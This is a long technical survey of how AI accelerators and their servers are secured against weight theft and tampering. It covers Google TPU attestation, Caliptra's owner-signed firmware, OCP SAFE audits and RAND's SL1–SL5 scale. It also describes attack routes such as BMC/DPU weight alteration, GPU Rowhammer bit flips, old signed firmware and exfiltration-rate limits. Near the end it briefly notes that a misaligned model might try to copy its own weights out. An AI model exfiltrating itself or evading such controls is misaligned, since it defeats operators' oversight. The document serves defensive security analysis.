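When a machine fails, Google stops giving it customer jobs and tries to reinstall its software automatically. Google Cloud says most failures come from bugs in software rollouts, and Google automatically halts a rollout if failures start to rise. This is a practical way to handle the harmless mismatches that a rack with 144 attesting parts would produce. It works because Google decides what every machine should be running and can tell a bad rollout from an isolated fault.

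### What is documented for each TPU generation

A TPU with its own root of trust could be one more entry in such a policy. Google's paper uses a CPU and a network card as its example and does not describe how a TPU tray would fit into the policy. Evidence on particular TPUs comes from other sources.

| TPU | Security features that Google describes | Caliptra named? |
|---|---|---|
| Trillium (6th generation) | Google extended its Titanium architecture to TPU hardware, with attestation that starts from Titan | No |
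| Ironwood (7th) | Internal root of trust, secure boot, secure test and debug, support for reporting measurements over PCIe | No |
| TPU 8t and 8i (8th) | None on Google's product page | No |
| TPU 8tx (8th) | Protection of data and weights while in use | No |

The Trillium entry comes from Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief about a service for phone users. Google says Trillium was the first TPU generation to get Titanium, so the older TPUs it still runs may have less protection.

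The most specific evidence is for Ironwood. The Hot Chips talk *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) lists an integrated root of trust with hardware support for secure boot and for secure testing and debugging. The chip also supports two PCIe features, Data Object Exchange and Component Measurement and Authentication, which together carry SPDM attestation over PCIe. The slides describe what the hardware supports but don't show how much of it Google has switched on.

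An Ironwood tray holds four TPUs. Each has a fast PCIe connection to the host CPU and a slower one to Google's own baseboard management controller (BMC).

No public document identifies a TPU generation that contains Caliptra. Google's Titanium document of September 2024 lists TPUs among the chips whose firmware Caliptra covers, but names no model. Ironwood's internal root of trust is the most likely candidate because it does the same job as Caliptra and appeared after that document, but Google could equally have used its own design.

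It is also unclear whether the links between TPUs, including the cables between racks, are encrypted. Ironwood connects up to 9,216 chips in one system, and its links carry the same kind of training data as NVLink. Google says it distrusts, on principle, every cable, connector and circuit board outside the chip package. For machine learning, though, it says only that some of its infrastructure uses "proprietary transport security mechanisms", without naming the links or the method.

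In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx for regulated companies and governments. Infobae's *Google presenta las nuevas TPU 8tx y 8i Max* (2026) reports Google's claim that data and model weights stay protected and isolated even during processing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, the 8tx uses the same chip as the TPU 8t, Google's part for large training runs, but replaces the Arm-based host CPU with a fifth-generation AMD EPYC. Google probably chose EPYC for AMD's SEV-SNP, which would allow confidential virtual machines on the host. Google has not explained how a customer would check the TPU itself.

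The 8tx is mainly for inference and small-scale training, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists it as "coming soon". A company training a frontier model on TPUs would more likely use the 8t, for which Google makes no comparable claim.

### Private AI Compute and its outside review

The fullest account of TPU attestation in use covers Private AI Compute, which runs Google's Gemini models on requests too demanding for a phone. A request first reaches servers with AMD CPUs, where the software runs in confidential virtual machines. These servers pass it to TPU servers that Google calls a hardened TPU platform. Google says the platform's properties are comparable to those of a confidential computing environment, but does not describe it as one in the usual sense.

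Nobody can open a command shell on the TPU servers. Google's attestation starts from Titan and covers everything from the first changeable code to the operating system. Google calls it "internal-facing" because its own systems compare the measurements with internal reference values. The user's phone checks that the server it contacts can use a particular key, which Google releases only to servers that have passed this attestation. The phone never receives the TPU's measurements.

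Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the service. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. They examined the TPU platform as part of the architecture review, which took 21 of those days. The detailed work afterwards covered software such as the entry server, the encryption between servers and the service that hides users' network addresses. The consultants did not report testing the TPU's secure boot or root of trust, so the review provides little evidence about whether those would withstand an attack.

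The reviewers identified Borg Prime, the system that assigns tasks across Google's network, as the central gatekeeper. It checks each server's attestation and issues a token that the other servers accept as proof. The reviewers concluded that the design strongly protects against a malicious insider, such as a system administrator. Google as an organisation could still expose user data, for example by having Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server.

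Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable because the known ways to compute on encrypted data are far too slow for a modern AI model, so users have to trust whoever makes the hardware. Users do have to trust the maker, but it does not follow that the maker also has to be the only verifier. NVIDIA's customers have to trust its chips too, but they can check the reports themselves.

Google publishes hashes of the service's application programs in a public ledger before the programs handle any traffic. An outsider can use the ledger to see which programs Google has declared, but not which one a given server is running. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

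The review concerned users' data in a service that only runs finished models. The ban on shell access should also make it harder for one administrator to copy weights from those TPU servers. The review is not evidence about training clusters, where engineers usually need more access to debug jobs.

### Servers that Google did not design

On Google's own boards, the BMC accepts only two encrypted protocols, the internet standard TLS and Google's equivalent, ALTS. Google also runs machines built to other companies' designs, where it cannot choose what the BMC accepts. It puts one of its Titanium offload processors in front of these machines as a proxy for their native management traffic. Google's code then handles the login, permissions and encryption, so a weakness in the supplier's version of these should matter less.

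Google's proxy could make it harder to exploit a flaw like the one that let a BMC administrator take over the HMC on NVIDIA's boards, because an attacker would first have to get past the proxy to reach the BMC. The HMC would still have the flaw until Google installed NVIDIA's fix.

The only machine type Google names in this context is X4, which is for workloads that need very large amounts of memory and is not an accelerator server. Google says the rule applies to machines with third-party designs, so it may well cover NVIDIA-based servers, but no public document confirms this.

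Google's attestation policies can also cover other companies' parts, because each entry includes its own root certificate. An entry for an NVIDIA GPU could name NVIDIA's root, which would let Google reject a GPU with the wrong firmware even though Google cannot sign the GPU's firmware.

Customers who rent a whole physical server could try to leave malicious firmware behind for the next tenant. Google power-cycles the entire system between such customers and checks that its measurements match the expected values.

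### Google's case for its internal controls

Because Google owns the whole chain for its TPU servers, it writes, signs and installs fixes itself, and can cut off any machine that lacks them. By contrast, after AMD fixed its February 2025 flaws, Supermicro still had to test the update before its customers could install it.

The drawback is that nobody outside Google can overrule it. Google's main safeguard is to require several people for sensitive actions, so that one employee, or someone who has stolen an employee's account, cannot carry out an attack alone. The table lists the most important keys and the protection Google describes for each.

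| Key | What it controls | Protection described |
|---|---|---|
| Titan firmware signing key | The firmware that Titan runs | Offline hardware vault; use needs approval from a quorum |
| Factory keys that certify new Titans | Which Titans count as genuine | Each key works in one device, which loses it when the power goes off |
| Root keys of most internal services | Which services and requests Google's systems accept | Offline vaults and safes, or a group of servers that must agree |
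| Signing key for processors' boot firmware | The firmware that Titan lets a processor start | No specific protection described |
| Attestation policy key | The firmware and parts that a machine may have | Google can revoke policies; no account of who can use the key |

Each Titan gets its identity at the factory, in a locked room with cameras and no people inside. The chip generates its own secret, as OCP recommends, and burns it into its fuses. A special Titan, sealed in epoxy, then signs the new chip's public key, and Google records the key in a registry. When a server joins the production network, Google can look up its Titan there and reject a chip that did not come from the factory.

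Requiring approval from several people protects well against a bribed engineer or a stolen password, but not against an order from the company's leadership or a government. Customers also cannot confirm that the approvals took place. This hardly matters for Gemini's weights, which belong to Google, but a rival AI company that trains on rented TPUs has to accept Google's word, backed by contracts and audits.

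Even customers who use confidential virtual machines depend on Google to some extent. Google Cloud says its attestation service collects endorsements directly from the hardware vendors, applies reference values and policies that Google manages, and gives the customer a signed result.

Apple negotiated stronger protections for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests from Apple devices, which it extended to Google's data centres in June 2026. The servers there use NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs and Google's Titan chips, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware in the service, and Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

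Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple announced the service before all of these protections were in place and planned to phase them in over the summer.

Apple does not say why it chose NVIDIA GPUs over TPUs, but its rule about independent vendors would be hard to meet on a TPU server because Google makes both the accelerator and the Titan chip that would attest it.

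## Caliptra in AI accelerators and the owner's signing key

On NVIDIA's accelerator boards, only NVIDIA can sign the firmware. Caliptra, an open design for an on-die root of trust, can also require a signature from the device's owner. A data-centre operator could use this to stop a chip from running firmware the operator has not approved, even if the chip maker has signed it.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra at an Open Compute Project summit in 2022 as a design for future CPUs, GPUs, network cards and drives, according to Phoronix's *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust*. According to ABI Research, the Open Compute Project issued version 1.0 of the specification in March 2024 and version 2.0 in July 2025, and the CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that maintains the code, released the 2.1 hardware design in October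 2025.

### What the block adds to a chip

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes a small microcontroller with its own boot ROM, memory, cryptographic hardware and key store. The microcontroller should take up less than one square millimetre of a large chip and sits beside the chip maker's own security engine. The project wants companies to use the hardware design and firmware unmodified, so that chips from different makers identify themselves and report measurements in the same form.

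Caliptra is among the first parts of the chip to start. Its identity begins with a secret in the fuses, as on other devices, but the certificate chain has an extra link for the owner:

chip maker's authority → factory identity → owner's identity → first firmware → main firmware → reporting key.

The owner's identity is a second key that the owner can renew after delivery.

Caliptra also stores measurements for the rest of the chip. Before running the next stage, each stage of the accelerator's firmware hashes it and sends the hash to Caliptra. Caliptra can then sign these measurements for an SPDM report. Caliptra's ROM holds at most eight of them until its main firmware has started. If a chip sends more, it has to switch off attestation until the next cold start.

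Caliptra can update its main firmware without restarting the chip, so it keeps a cumulative measurement beside the current one. Suppose one chip went from release A to B to C and another went straight from A to C. If B turns out to have an exploitable flaw, the cumulative measurements show that only the first chip was exposed, even though both now run C.

### Two signatures on one firmware image

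Caliptra's firmware package includes a manifest containing the hashes of its programs, a security version number, and the keys and signatures of the chip maker ("vendor") and the owner. At a cold start, the boot ROM runs the usual secure boot checks for the vendor and a second set for the owner.

1. It checks the vendor's list of keys against the hash in the fuses, and the key in use against the list.
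2. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the owner hash recorded for this device.
3. It confirms that no fuse marks the vendor's key as revoked.
4. It verifies the vendor's signature on the manifest, then the owner's.
5. It compares each program's hash with the manifest, and the security version with the minimum in the fuses.

The vendor and the owner each sign the manifest twice, once with a 384-bit elliptic-curve key and once with a method that should withstand future quantum computers. The owner's signature also covers a field reserved for the owner, which the vendor's signature leaves out, so the owner can fill in that field and sign after the vendor without invalidating the vendor's signature.

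Neither the vendor nor the owner can install firmware without the other's signature, so the owner can't install its own modified build unless the vendor signs it. CHIPS Alliance calls this arrangement "dual signature verification of equal imposition".

If the device has no recorded owner hash, the ROM skips the comparison in step 2 and accepts any owner key that arrives with the firmware. An intruder could then sign a vendor release with their own key. Caliptra includes the owner's key in its measurements, so a remote verifier could still notice an unfamiliar key.

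### An update the operator has not approved

Suppose an operator has recorded its key hash on a cluster of accelerators and signed release 7 of Caliptra's firmware. The chip maker signs release 8, but the operator wants to test it before signing it. An intruder who controls a server's BMC tries to install release 8 anyway.

| Package the intruder sends | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Release 8 with the vendor's signature and the intruder's own "owner" key | Fails, because the key's hash differs from the recorded one |
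| Release 8 with the operator's public key and signature copied from release 7 | Fails, because the signature belongs to release 7's manifest |
| Release 7 with both original signatures | Succeeds, but changes nothing |

If the intruder sends release 8 as a live update, the failed check is non-fatal under the specification, so release 7 presumably keeps running. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's runtime firmware has separate error codes for a bad vendor signature and a bad owner signature, which helps the operator tell an unapproved release from a fake one. If the intruder instead writes release 8 to flash and restarts the chip, the failure is fatal and the accelerator needs an approved image before it can work again. An intruder can therefore still put machines out of service, even though the owner's key keeps unapproved firmware from running.

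Once the operator has tested release 8, it signs the manifest and distributes the package. If the release fixes a flaw, the cluster stays vulnerable until then. An older release that the operator once approved would also pass verification, unless its security version is below the minimum in the fuses.

### Setting and transferring ownership

The simplest way to record an owner is to burn the hash of the owner's key into fuses. This is permanent, so a later buyer of the accelerator would need the first owner's signature on every release.

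Caliptra 2.1 adds a reversible way to assign ownership of a device. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes how a second controller in the Caliptra subsystem (the larger version of the block) handles this. The owner has a code key, which signs firmware, and a lock key, which controls ownership.

1. The operator sends both public keys to an unowned device through the BMC and resets it. The keys are now in force but disappear at the next power cycle.
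2. To make ownership last, the operator sends a lock command signed with the lock key. The device writes an ownership record to flash, seals it with a secret key and burns one fuse.
3. At each later start, the device checks the seal and loads the owner's hash before it accepts Caliptra's firmware.
4. To release the device, the operator signs a random challenge with the lock key. The device burns another fuse and erases the record.

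The number of burned fuses, n, tells the device whether it has an owner. An odd number means that it is locked, and an even number that it is not. The sealing key also depends on n:

k_n = KDF(R, n),

where R is a secret unique to the chip and KDF is a one-way function for deriving keys. A first lock takes n from 0 to 1, a release takes it to 2, and a new owner's lock takes it to 3. If the first owner kept a copy of its record from n = 1 and put it back, the device would check the seal with k_3 and reject it. A record from another accelerator fails too, because R differs.

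If each change uses one fuse, 128 fuses allow 128 changes, or 64 cycles of locking and releasing. The documentation's example gives twice as many, which doesn't fit its rule.

The first step requires no authentication, so anyone with sufficient access to the BMC can claim an unowned device. An operator who doesn't want to sign firmware can lock the device without a code key, which at least stops someone else from claiming it.

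The vendor may also be able to end an owner's control. If a locked device's record is damaged or missing, the holder of the vendor's recovery key can release the device, leaving it without an owner. This helps an operator who has lost every copy of the record. But the record is stored in ordinary flash, which the design does not assume is secure. A vendor, or a thief with its recovery key, could therefore remove the owner and install a new one if they could also damage the record. The operator's verifier should detect the new owner key. A chip maker can prevent such a takeover by leaving the recovery key's fuses empty, but then the vendor cannot use this method to release a device whose record is lost.

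### How far the owner's key reaches

An accelerator runs much more firmware than Caliptra's, but in Caliptra 1.0 and 1.1 the owner's signature covers only Caliptra's. The chip maker decides how to check the rest, and the chip sends Caliptra the measurements.

Version 1.2 extends the owner's control through a signed list. According to CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest*, the list can hold the hashes of up to 127 firmware images for the rest of the chip. The owner must sign it, but the vendor's signature is optional. An entry can also tell Caliptra to skip the hash check for an image, so an owner should read the list before signing. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.1* explains that Caliptra 1.x only reports whether an image's hash is on the list. The list's effect therefore depends on the chip maker's security engine, which determines whether to request the check and whether to act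 on the result.

Caliptra 2.x can also help block unapproved firmware if the chip maker uses the subsystem. Caliptra then checks the second controller's firmware in memory that this controller cannot reach, and gives it access only if the firmware's hash is on the list. The second controller fetches the remaining firmware and requests Caliptra's approval for each image. For each approved image, Caliptra sends a hardware signal that can be used to keep unapproved code from running, but the specification leaves that wiring to the chip's designers.

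| Version | Caliptra's own firmware | Rest of the accelerator's firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | Needs the owner's signature if the device has an owner hash | Measured only |
| 1.2 | Same | Owner signs a list, and the chip maker's code enforces it or not |
| 2.x without the subsystem | Same | Chip maker's code still in charge |
| 2.x with the subsystem | Same | Caliptra approves each image; enforcement depends partly on the chip's wiring |

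An operator who knows only that an accelerator "contains Caliptra" doesn't know how much firmware the owner's signature would control. On a large GPU, some of the most important firmware may arrive with the driver, as NVIDIA's resource manager does, and the owner's power to reject firmware would mean little if it didn't cover that image.

### Accelerators that contain Caliptra

According to CHIPS Alliance's presentation *Caliptra* (2025), the four founding companies form Caliptra's technical committee, which decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and licenses the trademark. Anyone may contribute to the design or build it into a chip. Membership does not commit a company to using the design in a product.

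| Company | Role | Evidence for Caliptra in an AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Founder | None in its documentation for Hopper and Blackwell, which describes NVIDIA's own FSP |
| AMD | Founder | None in its Instinct firmware notes and bulletins |
| Google | Founder | TPUs are on Google's list of chips that Caliptra covers, but Google names no model |
| Microsoft | Founder | Microsoft's 2023 post on the project names no accelerator |

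Google's statement is the strongest of the four. The blanks for the other companies are weak evidence that they don't use Caliptra, because a vendor could announce it in a launch presentation and leave it out of its firmware notes. The code is also free to use, so a chip might contain it without being labeled as Caliptra.

An operator with access to an accelerator's certificates could check them for signs of Caliptra. The Caliptra specification fixes the names in several of these certificates, such as "Caliptra 1.0 LDevID" for the owner's identity. A chain with those names would be good evidence that Caliptra is present and enabled.

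Caliptra's adoption is easier to show outside accelerators. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its TCU, a separate security chip for servers, and Microsoft has called the memory maker SK hynix a key adopter. Antmicro's project page, *Caliptra*, lists GPUs and TPUs among the intended uses, which does not establish that any have adopted it. More announcements may come at the Open Compute Project's summit on 12–15 October 2026, where CHIPS Alliance (2026) expects several sessions on Caliptra, including some on device identity and attesting whole chip packages.

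### Outside reviews under OCP SAFE

An owner who can refuse a firmware release needs some basis for approving one, but few operators can inspect an accelerator's firmware because most of the source code is closed. The Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework Enablement programme (SAFE) lets many customers rely on one review. Bryankel (2023) says in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, that Microsoft and Google introduced SAFE with the Open Compute Project because cloud providers had been commissioning separate audits whose results few others could see.

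The device's vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list that includes NCC Group, IOActive and Tetrel Security. The reviewer starts with a threat model, examines the firmware and gives the vendor a confidential report. After the vendor has fixed the problems, the reviewer can check the fixes and write a short report. According to Tetrel Security's *Open Compute Project*, the short report is machine-readable and digitally signed. It covers where the code came from, how the vendor develops it and how the reviewer looked for vulnerabilities.

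The programme's "approved" label can mislead. Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* applies it once the reviewer has submitted its report, but NCC Group stresses that there is no pass or fail. A short report is evidence that a competent outsider reviewed the device, and its value depends on what the review covered. Tetrel Security lists physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip to make it skip a check, under the third of three scopes, so a review with a narrower scope would not cover them.

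There is little public evidence for accelerators. In October 2023, Bryankel described AMD as one of the first companies to prototype publishing a short audit, for the MI300X, but did not identify the reviewer or the firmware, or give the findings. It is unclear whether AMD published the report or whether any other GPU has been through the programme. AMD has since disclosed several flaws in MI300X firmware. Published reviews are easier to find for other server parts. AMI links to 2024 reports on its BIOS and BMC firmware, and SK hynix published one on a solid-state drive.

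NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra for Microsoft, partly to find out whether an attacker could silently drop a measurement, whether signing leaked information about the device's secrets, and whether the defences against disturbing the chip were sound. A review of Caliptra's code benefits every chip that contains it, but does not cover the rest of the chip or how the maker connected the two.

### What the chip maker still controls

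The owner's key takes effect after delivery, when the chip maker has already made the most important choices. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, factory test equipment burns the vendor's key hashes and the device secret into the chip, then requests a certificate for the new identity. Someone who controlled this stage could burn the wrong key hash. They could also copy the secret if the factory generates it outside the chip. The specification allows the secret to be generated either inside or outside the chip.

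Caliptra lets an owner protect itself against a copied factory secret. The chip has two 16-byte fuse slots that the owner can fill with random data on delivery, and it mixes this data into a new device identity for the owner. A thief with only the factory secret can't compute the new key. The owner has to register the new identity over a connection it trusts, because the thief could otherwise register a forged one. From then on, the owner should reject any other identity for that device, even one certified by the factory key. This does not help against a chip maker that altered the circuit or the ROM, since the altered part would produce the attestation report.

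The measurements depend on the chip maker too. When the chip's own code measures the accelerator's firmware, Caliptra signs whatever values it receives, so its identity and signature would still be valid if those values were false. The specification's threat model lists a chip that sends false measurements as a threat but gives no countermeasure.

Accelerators with identical Caliptra code could also differ widely in their resistance to physical attack, because many of the defences lie outside the shared design. The chip maker has to shield the fuses and monitor voltage and temperature, and it chooses whether the key that scrambles the device secret is unique to each chip or shared across a product. A unique key is safer, because an attacker who extracted a shared one by destroying a single chip could use it against the others. The specification covers attacks from outside the package, such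 as disturbing the power supply or measuring electromagnetic signals, but excludes those that open it. IOActive (2026) recommends that reviews of a root of trust ideally include the circuit design and physical tests.

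## Ways to steal model weights and which checks stop them

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale often used to discuss how well an AI company protects its models. RAND interviewed more than thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with suppliers' equipment. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skills, and defined a security level for each.

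| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND asks of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted storage for weights; security updates, including firmware, within 21 days on production systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Machines for weights that no other organisation shares; critical updates within seven days |
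| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; source-code audits |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Formal verification of key components; strict limits on hardware suppliers; complete network isolation |

RAND puts a root of trust at the lowest level of its security scale because reasonably modern machines come with one. RAND's main requirement for accelerators is confidential computing at SL4. The protected environment must resist physical attacks, generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it, and run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

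The last two conditions suit a server that answers users' questions. But a training job has to save copies of the weights, so its code must be able to output them encrypted, and thousands of GPUs need a way to share the key.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, but RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production on GPUs in mid-2024. Some experts thought hardware limits on output would be very effective and cheap, while others expected them to fail and to hamper legitimate work.

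### What has changed since 2024

NVIDIA has since made confidential computing available for eight GPUs at a time and added encryption between GPUs on Blackwell. Physical protection has improved less. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial threat models for accelerators still exclude physical attacks.

Their document is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It asks much more of accelerators than RAND did:

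- The accelerator, not the host, decides which of its memory the host can read.
- Accelerators authenticate one another before they exchange data, without relying on the host.
- Each accelerator checks signatures on all the code it runs, including the compiled programs of the training job.
- Tamper protection covers the compute cores and the memory, where data is unencrypted.
- Attestation continues while the machine runs, with logs that reveal any alteration.

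Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's protected environment. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the CPU from the trusted part of the system. They also warn of composition attacks, in which an intruder combines individually harmless, approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. The accelerator's firmware could check the sequence, or the developer could merge the operations into a few large programs and verify those.

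The draft requires accelerators to accept only firmware images that the manufacturer has signed. Old releases meet this requirement, as does any image the manufacturer signs under pressure.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's framework beyond weights to training methods and design know-how, and lists 44 attack vectors for them. Secure hardware can do less to protect these insights, since an employee can pass on some of them in a short conversation.

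### Implanted firmware and old signed firmware

In a training cluster with confidential computing off, an HGX H100 server holds model weights in the memory of its eight GPUs, which totals 640 GB. The weights also pass through host memory whenever the job loads or saves the model. One server may hold only part of a large model, but a method that steals weights from one server will usually work on the others.

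An intruder with administrator rights on the host could write modified firmware to a flash chip, where it would survive an operating system reinstall. Secure boot should stop this on the GPUs, the NVSwitches and the management controller (HMC). The external root of trust (ERoT) rejects the image at the next start and switches to the backup copy. Its signed report should also show that a stored copy no longer matches.

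Other parts of the server have weaker or unknown protection. The PCIe retimers have no ERoT, and the drives, power supplies and some network adapters depend on whatever protections their makers built in. Malicious firmware in an adapter could copy weights from host memory unless the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, blocks it. Encrypting stored weights makes a malicious drive less useful to a thief.

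For SL4, RAND recommends source-code audits of all the hardware and calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap". Much of NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed-source, so an operator cannot commission such an audit without NVIDIA's help.

Installing an old firmware release with a known flaw is easier because the intruder doesn't need to forge a signature. As on the switch trays, raising the minimum version in the fuses would block the old release. Otherwise, the operator could detect it only by checking the firmware against their own list of acceptable releases.

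RAND's update deadlines are hard to meet for accelerator boards. When AMD fixed four flaws in the MI300X, Supermicro was still testing the update about six months after AMD's first build. RAND's limit at SL2 is 21 days. An operator that updates on time remains exposed if the hardware still accepts the old version.

### A compromised management controller

Whoever controls a server's BMC has full access to the server. Attackers can also target the accelerator board's own controller, which NVIDIA calls the HMC. NVIDIA has fixed flaws that gave a BMC administrator control of the HMC, and AMD has fixed less serious flaws in its equivalent.

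Secure boot and attestation do not show who is logged in to a controller or what that person is doing.

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated what an attacker could do from this position. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), a post on Eclypsium's blog, describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA. According to *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report on Scripps News, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights on an NVIDIA computing platform. The altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

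The attacker generally needs network access to the BMC or to a data-processing unit (DPU, a programmable network card), and the operator must have disabled certain protections. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

The demonstration was about sabotage, but an attacker who can read the machine's memory can also copy weights from it. How much they could copy depends on which memory they can read. The CNN report does not distinguish between host memory, which holds the weights briefly during training, and GPU memory, which holds them throughout.

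Geller (2026) writes in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that compromising any one component could let adversaries change weights. The demonstration supports a narrower claim because it started from a DPU or BMC on a machine with some protections turned off.

Eclypsium sells monitoring for firmware and AI infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other security tools would miss such an attack. NVIDIA has the opposite interest. Its spokesperson told CNN that the hypothetical scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium also says protections are available, though their effect depends on how operators configure them. The two companies disagree mainly about how alarming the result is.

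Attestation could help by checking configuration, but today's reports leave much of it out. The DPU could run genuine firmware throughout such an attack, and a GPU's report does not cover the host's IOMMU settings. Operators also have reasons to relax these settings, and AMD's tuning guide for the MI300X recommends doing so. A confidential virtual machine should reduce the risk, because a device outside the protected environment would read only encrypted data.

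### A stolen or compelled signing key

A thief who had the private key that signs GPU firmware could create a malicious image that passes every secure boot check. An operator who also uses attestation might still detect the image, because NVIDIA signs its reference manifests under a separate certificate chain, and a thief with only the firmware key could not publish a matching hash.

A government that compelled NVIDIA to cooperate could obtain both signatures. RAND warns that its analysis understates the difficulty for AI companies in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

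An owner's signature, as in Caliptra, or the operator's own list of approved hashes would block such an image until the operator approved it. But an operator that cannot inspect the firmware would probably approve what looked like a routine release. If the vendor recorded every release in a public ledger, as Google does for the programs in Private AI Compute, customers could at least spot an image that only one of them had received.

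In the best-known theft of NVIDIA's signing material, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the company in February 2022 and leaked files including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware.

Those certificates identified NVIDIA's software to Windows. GPU firmware uses different keys, and there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained any of them, though outsiders cannot rule it out. Windows could have refused the certificates based on their expiry dates, but a boot ROM usually has no reliable clock and cannot enforce a date. To retire a stolen firmware key, the manufacturer has to revoke it in the device's fuses or in a signed list of keys.

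Another group, INC Ransom, later claimed to have taken about 650 GB of data from NVIDIA, covering projects from 2019 to 2026. Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* reports that the claimed material includes firmware and debugging files for BIOS, BMC and CPLD chips. NVIDIA had not confirmed the theft, and the group's list of files does not include signing keys. Debugging files could help an attacker find flaws in signed firmware but would not let them sign new firmware.

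### Corruption after a clean boot

An intruder who exploits a flaw in running firmware or in the GPU driver changes memory, not flash. The signed report describes what the machine loaded, so it still matches its reference values. Some of these flaws, such as AMD's JPEG-decoding flaws, let one customer read another's data. RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines with other organisations keeps other customers off the machine, but not a malicious program among the company's own jobs.

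Rowhammer attacks can change memory without exploiting a software flaw. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and accessing some rows very frequently can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows until a bit flips. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that this works on a GPU by flipping eight bits in an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory.

A single flip can ruin a model. In a 16-bit floating-point number, the exponent has five bits. If the top one changes from 0 to 1, the exponent rises by 16 and the number grows by a factor of

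2¹⁶ = 65,536.

A single bit flip can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 655. In the Toronto tests, one such flip cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from about 80% to under 1%.

That is sabotage, but work from 2026 is more relevant to theft. The Toronto group's GPUBreach used bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which determine the memory each program can reach. This let an ordinary program read and write other programs' data on the GPU, and the researchers then took control of the host. Two other groups reported related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge.

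These attacks succeeded on cards with GDDR6 memory, and the results may not hold for training GPUs such as the H100. Those GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, which has a different internal layout and different error correction. The Toronto group saw no bit flips on an A100, which also uses HBM, but one test on an older GPU does not show that newer ones are safe.

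NVIDIA advises A6000 users to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits. On that card, ECC can slow AI workloads by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory. Data-centre GPUs with HBM normally run with ECC on. With ECC on, an attacker would have to flip several bits close together, and failed attempts would probably appear in the GPU's error log, which operators can monitor. The attack would not show up in an attestation report.

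### Copying weights by ordinary means

The training job can read the weights because it has to update them. An administrator or researcher who can change the job can make it write an extra copy, and every device on the node would still pass attestation. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models among the possible thieves, since a misaligned model might try to copy itself out, and expect much the same defences to work against it.

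Outsiders can get the same access with stolen credentials. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes unauthorised activity on one of NVIDIA's cloud platforms between 4 and 20 October 2026. The SSH keys at risk let customers log in to their rented machines. NVIDIA replaced the keys and found no evidence of misuse. Logging in with a valid key would not change any firmware measurement.

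Most defences against this route are outside the accelerator. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights and require several people to approve each copy. It also suggests limiting how much data can leave.

Suppose a model has a size of S when each weight takes 16 bits. A copy with 4 bits per weight can still perform well, and RAND thinks that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might already be dangerous. The smallest useful copy could then be

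S × 1/4 × 1/4 = S/16.

RAND's example of a limit at SL4 is 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, the small copy would take

(1/16) / 0.05 = 1.25 years

to get out, compared with 20 years for the full model. For this reason RAND advises operators to assume that the effective size of a model is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory.

Limits for individual people are weaker. One of RAND's examples for SL3 gives each researcher 1 GB of output a month, for up to fifty accounts. The small copy of a 1 TB model is 62.5 GB, which an intruder would need more than five years to extract through one account but only about five weeks through all fifty. The quota works only together with a limit on the total, such as RAND's example of 1% of the weights per year.

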